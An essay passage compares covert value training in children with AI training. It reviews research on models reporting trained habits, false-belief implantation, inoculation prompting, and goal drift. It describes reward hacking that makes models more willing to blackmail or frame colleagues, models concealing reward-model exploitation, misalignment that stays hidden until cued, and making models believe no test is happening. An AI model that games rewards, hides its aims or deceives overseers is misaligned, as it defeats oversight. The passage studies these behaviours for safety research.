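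Under Mele's conditions, it matters how the method worked. Nora returned the purse herself, enjoyed the owner's gratitude, and had sixteen years to compare what she had learned with how her friends behaved. Her parents gave her false evidence, but she used her own judgement on it, and much of what she learned later was real. If they had instead hired a hypnotist to make her feel sick whenever she lied, they would have bypassed that judgement. It also matters whether she can now act otherwise. Suppose a friend is hiding in her flat from a violent husband, and he comes to the door. If Nora judges that she ought to lie to him and can do it, she isn't stuck with her aversion to lying. If she can't bring herself to lie, her aversion is more like Alice's craving.

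The answer to the commenter's question about the process depends on why her parents did it. If she was losing friends because she lied and her parents wanted to help, the process served something she cares about. If they wanted her to inform on her older brother, she has reason to reexamine what they taught her. She might keep her dislike of deceiving people but drop the feeling that she must answer every question an authority asks.

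### Losing the value or losing trust in the teacher

Whatever Nora decides about honesty, she has reason to trust her parents less. They deceived her for years, so she knows they will do it when they think the cause is good enough. That casts doubt on anything she believes only on their word, such as their account of how her grandfather died. Whether it also damages her honesty depends on what the honesty rests on:

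| What supports Nora's honesty | After she reads the notebook |
|---|---|
| Her parents' assurance that honest people do better in life | Much weaker, since she trusts them less |
| The lies she saw people exposed for as a child | Weaker, since most were staged |
| Her wish to be like her parents, whom she thought honest | Badly damaged |
| Friendships in which people can believe one another | Unaffected |
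| Her knowledge of how it feels when someone deceives her | Stronger |

If Nora has only the first three, she may reasonably stop valuing honesty when she stops trusting her parents. This is more likely if she finds out at nine than at twenty-three, because she will have had less time to develop her own reasons. If she has the last two, she can stop believing her parents and go on being honest.

Honesty is an unusually favorable example, because discovering the deception can itself support the value. If Nora is furious that her parents lied to her, she is judging them by the value they instilled. It would be strange for her to conclude that because lying to her was wrong, she may as well lie to other people. She could object on other grounds, such as their interference with her freedom, but that gives her no reason to start lying either. But if a child's parents secretly steered her toward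 obedience, her anger at them doesn't rely on that value, and she has just learned that the people she obeyed were willing to trick her.

A careful reasoner in Nora's place would revise her beliefs more than most people do, because she would notice how much of her evidence about liars came from her uncle's acting. But she would still have no better reason than anyone else to lie to her friends.

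## Applying the findings to AI systems

Researchers can compare open and covert training more directly in AI systems than in children, because the same child can't be raised twice. They can copy a language model, train each copy differently and ask all the copies the same questions. They can also train a model to accept a falsehood, tell it what they did, and see whether it still acts as if the falsehood were true. Several teams ran experiments of this kind in 2025 and 2026, mostly to find better ways to audit or control models. Their results provide some evidence about whether models discover their training and whether its effects last, but hardly any about whether models judge that training to be manipulation, which none of the teams measured.

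### What models can report about their training

Developers often change a model's behavior by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Early in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuned models can describe habits that the examples demonstrated but did not state. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reused three of the same settings, training models to prefer gambles to safe payments, to write insecure code, or to get a person to say a chosen word without revealing the aim. When asked about their habits, the gambling models described them correctly every time. The insecure-code models did so 82% to 85% of the time and the word-game models 56% to 72%, depending on the word and the method of fine-tuning.

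Some of these questions hinted at the answer. "Do you write secure or insecure code?", for example, reveals which behavior is being tested. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked more open questions, such as whether a model had unusual characteristics that appeared only with certain prompts. They tested Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. These models named the behavior they had learned less than 10% of the time, and the larger ones did no better than the small ones. The researchers then added an adapter, a small component trained on other models whose habits they already knew. With it, the largest model described its behavior 77.3% of the time. Much of the information was evidently already in the model, but it rarely reported it without the adapter, just as Pew's respondents endorsed many reasons for leaving that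 they hadn't volunteered.

Larger models may give more accurate unaided reports. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained models to make choices that fitted the randomly generated preferences of 100 characters. Models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters learned to choose well but described the preferences unreliably. A 32-billion-parameter model began to describe them accurately without being trained to. All of these models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the low figures for unaided reports may understate what the leading models can do.

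Knowing that you have a habit is also different from knowing that someone gave it to you, or why. Shenoy and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the flaws of a reward model (a system that scores answers during training) and not to disclose this. Of 52 habits that served this aim, the model's answers disclosed 2 without the adapter and 16 with it. Even with the adapter, its answers never mentioned that it was trying to get high scores, although that was its own aim. A model examining itself would find even less evidence of a developer's private purpose, such as making it agreeable because agreeable models sell.

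A model can also learn about its training by reading. Developers and academics publish papers and blog posts about their methods, and some of this text becomes training material for later models. Ruth had no published account of her cousin to read. A model can know from public text that a company shaped its values, and roughly how companies do this. It is less likely to know which examples the company chose, or any purpose the company didn't publish.

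### Beliefs that outlast disclosure

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a model to accept false facts and then told it they had done so. For each fact, they generated 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated it as true, and fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on them. The 24 facts ranged from the plausible, such as a golfer turning down a move to a rival tour, to the absurd, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance. The researchers say a model believes a fact if it treats the fact roughly as it treats its other knowledge. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F, for example, should use that temperature when writing oven software.

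The researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered its belief only slightly, except for some absurd facts. Most of the beliefs also survived a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. Longer reasoning made little difference in a second model, which changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

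Knowing about the method didn't help the models resist it either. Some were trained on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about the method before the researchers used it on them, and they believed the false facts just as firmly. Others were trained on documents that opened with a notice that the text was synthetic and meant to make AI models believe something false. The notice weakened only the absurd beliefs. When the researchers asked directly, the models easily recognised that the documents were false, but they seem not to have applied this during training.

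These results partly support the argument about the flat Earth in Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement. A false law of gravity conflicts with much other knowledge, and it was among the easiest beliefs to dislodge. By the same argument, more capable models should recognize more falsehoods, but Slocum and colleagues found that among models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger ones believed the false facts at least as firmly as smaller ones. The researchers caution that future training might teach models to question their own beliefs. Models have also improved a great deal since the study.

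Such techniques are a form of concealed training, and safety researchers have a practical reason to want them. A model may behave well only because it has noticed a test, so a tester may want it to believe that no test is happening (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026). *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, the paper that makes this point, describes an attempt to build a single model that would believe any fact placed in its prompt. After training on 10,000 facts, the model acted on unfamiliar ones without mentioning the prompt in 86% of answers to simple questions, up from 9% before training. However, it abandoned a fact more easily when a user doubted it than models fine-tuned on that fact did.

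Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for not mentioning where a fact had come from, and warned that this made their measurements harder to trust. Measurements of perceived manipulation in AI systems would have the same problem. If a model has been trained not to discuss its training, the fact that it doesn't mention manipulation is little evidence that it didn't notice any.

Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that they tested isolated facts, while many uses of the technique would involve values or whole systems of belief. A model has no obvious reason to object to being taught a falsehood about cakes, but it might object if it learned that someone had covertly changed its values, since some models have resisted training they were told about.

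### Training with a stated reason

If concealment makes values fragile, telling a model the reason for its training might change what it learns. The closest experiments use inoculation prompting, which Tan, Woodruff and colleagues developed to stop models picking up unwanted traits along with useful ones (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025). They add an instruction asking for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and remove the instruction afterwards. In one test, every training example was in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" later answered in English, though still often in capitals.

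The technique can also prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow bad habit starts to behave badly in general. For example, models trained to write insecure code may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced this by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples.

That instruction gives no reason for writing insecure code and is hardly an honest account of what the developers want. Tan and colleagues suggest that it works by making the examples less surprising, reducing the need for training to change the model as a whole. An instruction of similar length that didn't mention the bad habit had no such effect. Inoculation prompting therefore shows that the description accompanying an example affects what a model learns from it, but it doesn't show that the description has to be true.

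Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, came closer to testing a reason. They gave a model 103 coding problems with faulty tests that it could pass only by reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by quitting the program before any test ran. Models that learned to cheat also became more willing to blackmail people or frame a colleague. When the training instructions said cheating was acceptable in this case, the models still cheated but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat.

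The researchers then tried supplying the justification in advance. Before the coding problems, they trained the model on about 56,000 documents explaining that reward hacking helps developers find and fix weaknesses. The model seemed convinced and defended this view even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had received no justification. The documents did not break the model's existing association between cheating and bad behavior, and may have strengthened it. Similarly, a child may be able to explain why the family goes to church without the explanation affecting what she learns from going.

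Even a justification given at the right moment may not work reliably. Jose and Stastny mention another team that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models it tested. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that inoculation prompting can leave bad behavior in place but hidden. The inoculated models passed ordinary tests but misbehaved when given instructions worded like those used in training, including some with the opposite meaning. Training a model on its own answers, or on examples that included reasoning, reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

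Developers also give models ordinary explanations. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, and uses in training, gives reasons for much of its guidance. Those reasons support values that Anthropic wants Claude to keep, whereas an inoculation prompt is meant to stop a habit from spreading. The inoculation experiments therefore can't show whether Anthropic's explanations make Claude's values last longer. To find out, researchers could teach the same value to several copies of a model, giving some a true reason, some a false one and some none, and then tell all of them the truth.

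### Peers, desires and new information in AI

The causes that the rival view emphasises have rough counterparts in AI, and researchers have tested these more thoroughly than the effects of discovery. Most of the tests concern goals that a model receives in its instructions, so the first question is how easily other pressures displace those goals.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They told each model either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions, then sent it news and emails that favoured the other goal. On a scale from 0 (no drift) to 1, models with a plain instruction to pursue profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, while those told to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A more forceful instruction reduced drift considerably. With it, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its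 goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes).

Newer models resist this pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Inherited Goal Drift*, and every newer model they tested kept to its goal for 30 rounds, apart from minor fluctuations. But when they let the weaker GPT-4o-mini drift from its goal first and then had a newer model take over, several newer models continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. This looks like peer influence, but it may be closer to Bem's idea that people infer their attitudes from their past behavior, because the newer model received a record of the earlier behavior, which would have looked like its own.

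Models also have something like conflicting desires. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents whose instructions favored one value while comments in the code argued for the opposing one. GPT-5 mini was told to put efficiency before security, and by the ninth of twelve requests it was breaking that instruction in every run. When told to put security first, it rarely drifted toward efficiency. The paper concludes that models more readily drop instructions that go against values they hold strongly, such as security and privacy. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception and drifted away from privacy.

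The agents dropped an instruction they had just received, probably because a value from their training overrode it. They acted like a woman raised to be honest who refuses when her new employer tells her to lie, because her upbringing has lasted. The result therefore shouldn't be read as support for the rival view, though it is easy to mistake for it.

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a better test of whether trained views themselves change. The researchers asked models for their opinions, exposed them to arguments or reading material, and asked again. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed. The first three columns cover moral dilemmas and safety questions, and the last covers political issues.

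| Model | Debate | Persuasion by information | Persuasion by appeal to norms | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 62.9% | 13.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 27.2% | 22.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 23.9% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 41.1% | 12.2% |

Nobody told these models anything about their training, so the pressures were orthogonal in the sense used here. Appeals to norms worked nearly as well as information, and slightly better on DeepSeek. When Geng and colleagues had the models choose tools that implied a moral or political position, the models' choices shifted too, though not always as much as what they said.

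But a model's opinions shifted only within a conversation. The training was unchanged, so a fresh copy would start with the original opinions, much as Ruth might skip church at university but attend whenever she goes home. A lasting change requires further training or a memory that carries text from one conversation to the next, which some AI products now have.

Further training can change a model's values without anyone intending it. In the clearest case, emergent misalignment, training on a few thousand examples of bad code can change how a model behaves in conversations unrelated to code. Jose and Stastny also cite a 2026 study by Korbak and colleagues, who tried to instil good values partway through a model's development and found that the effects often did not survive later training. Neither result depended on the model discovering that anyone had deceived it.

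### How AI systems differ from children

AI developers can choose a model's rewards and read much of its reasoning, two powers that Byrnes thinks parents lack. This should make a trained value more secure than an inherited one. But developers can still choose the wrong rewards. In reward hacking, for example, a model can satisfy the letter of a reward while learning something its developers didn't want.

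Developers can also retrain a model that goes wrong, whereas parents can do little about a wayward thirty-year-old. But experiments by Dubiński and colleagues give a reason not to rely on retraining. They trained models to write insecure code, then tried to repair them with up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The repaired models did well on standard tests but still misbehaved when a question contained cues from the original training. In a related experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a mix of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless examples. Fewer than 0.4% of its ordinary answers were misaligned, but the figure rose to 25% when the researchers asked for answers formatted like code. A model's ordinary answers can therefore mislead developers, much as Ruth's mother was misled when she took sitting quietly in church for devotion.

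AI systems have no adolescence and no family. A model doesn't reach an age at which it moves out, falls in love and finds new friends, so some of the most common occasions for leaving a religion never arise. A model that learned of a deception wouldn't feel the hurt of being deceived by a parent, but it would also lack the ties that lead people to forgive or stay. Affection is one reason people forgive their parents, and a marriage or a circle of friends may keep someone in a church long after she has stopped trusting its leaders.

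Children pick up values and skills together, whereas developers usually build a capable model first and work on its values afterwards. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, propose making AI training more like a childhood. They would rewrite the training text as the experiences of a single narrator, including talks with a kind grandfather, so that the model absorbs values from the start. They expect these values to be much harder to separate from the model's knowledge than values added later.

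They may be right, but much of the proposed method would be hidden. A second model would rewrite everything the new model reads, and nobody would need to state the values openly. Ruth's parents did something similar when they went through the school's reading lists. The new model would probably find out more easily than Ruth did, because the plan is in a published paper.

Easier discovery may be the most important difference. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, discovery went from a minor cause of leaving to the main one once everyone found out. Copies of a model also share the same training. Ruth's discovery affects only her, but if one copy drops a value when someone shows it evidence of deception, other copies will probably respond to the same evidence in the same way.

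### Whether resentment is only human

A common objection is that anger at manipulation is part of human psychology, so we have no reason to expect it in a machine. *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, another supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes the general case that children respond to an upbringing as they do because of how human brains work, and that an AI system built differently will respond differently. Its example is the Soviet attempt to create a perfectly selfless New Soviet Man, which failed because people were less malleable than the planners had hoped. An AI system put through the same programme, or through kindergarten, would also have responded in its own way.

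This argument counts equally against the hope of raising an AI system like a child and the fear that it will rebel like a teenager. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that, because their prediction that AI systems will end up with unwanted values doesn't depend on resentment.

A more specific version of the objection is that concealment would matter only for an AI system that cares about people on condition that they treat it well, and no developer is trying to build one. A system that firmly shares human values would keep them even if it learned that its developers had deceived it, and a system that cares nothing for people would be dangerous no matter how honestly they had treated it.

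A common argument is that developers may accidentally build an AI that would reject concealed training, because models learn from human writing. That writing includes many stories of people who love their parents but turn on them after discovering a plot. Models can evidently pick up attitudes toward particular people from their training text. In 2023 the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which Microsoft's chatbot Sydney declared its love for him, and Microsoft then restricted the chatbot. Roose later reported that other companies' models described him negatively, and that one from Meta responded that it hated him.

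The supplement's answer would be that imitating something is different from being it, since an AI system that imitates a drunk person doesn't become drunk. This difference may not matter much for safety. If a model with access to a company's files acts like a betrayed child, it can do the same damage whether or not it feels betrayed.

The reply shows that resentment is possible, but not that it is likely. Human writing also contains forgiving children, loyal employees and people who laugh about how their parents tricked them, and we don't know which of these a model would resemble. Emergent misalignment suggests that a small cue can bring out a whole character. Tan and colleagues produced some emergent misalignment by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, so the character can be hard to predict from the cue.

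A model could also react to a deception without anything like anger. Like Nora, it would have reason to doubt whatever it had accepted on its teachers' word. The suggestion that people object to a change mainly when they distrust the process behind it could apply to a reasoner with no feelings.

### Whether the rival view makes concealment safe

If young people mostly leave their parents' religion because of friends, desires or new facts, we can infer little from the number who leave about what an AI system would do if it discovered that its developers had manipulated it. The teenager in Raemon's comparison would then be an example of someone whom other influences affected more than their upbringing did. To that extent, the rival view weakens the analogy as evidence for the claim about concealed training.

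These findings don't show that developers can safely conceal what they are doing. The rival view is mainly about what share of departures each cause explains. For AI systems, it matters more how strongly a system reacts to discovering the concealment, and neither the surveys of people nor the experiments on models provide a good estimate of that. In the most relevant experiment, a model mostly kept believing what it had learned after being told its training was false, but the training covered only claims about cakes and golfers.

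The rival view also gives its own reasons to expect trained values to change. If values depend heavily on surroundings, a model that spends its time working with other agents, reading documents and arguing with users is exposed to many influences its developers didn't choose. Its memory or later training may preserve some of them. Being open with the model would not remove these influences, so a developer who avoided all deception would still have to check whether the values had lasted.

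Concealment could also make these pressures more effective. Someone trying to talk a model out of a value could show it evidence that its developers had lied about why they instilled it, an argument that wouldn't be available if the developers had been open. To measure the effect, researchers could teach the same value to two sets of copies of a model, one openly and one covertly, tell the second set the truth, and then apply the same pressure to both. Suppose 10% of each set would drop the value under pressure alone. If 12% of the covertly trained copies drop it once they also know about the deception, concealment has added little, but if 40% do, even developers who accept the rival view should worry about concealment.
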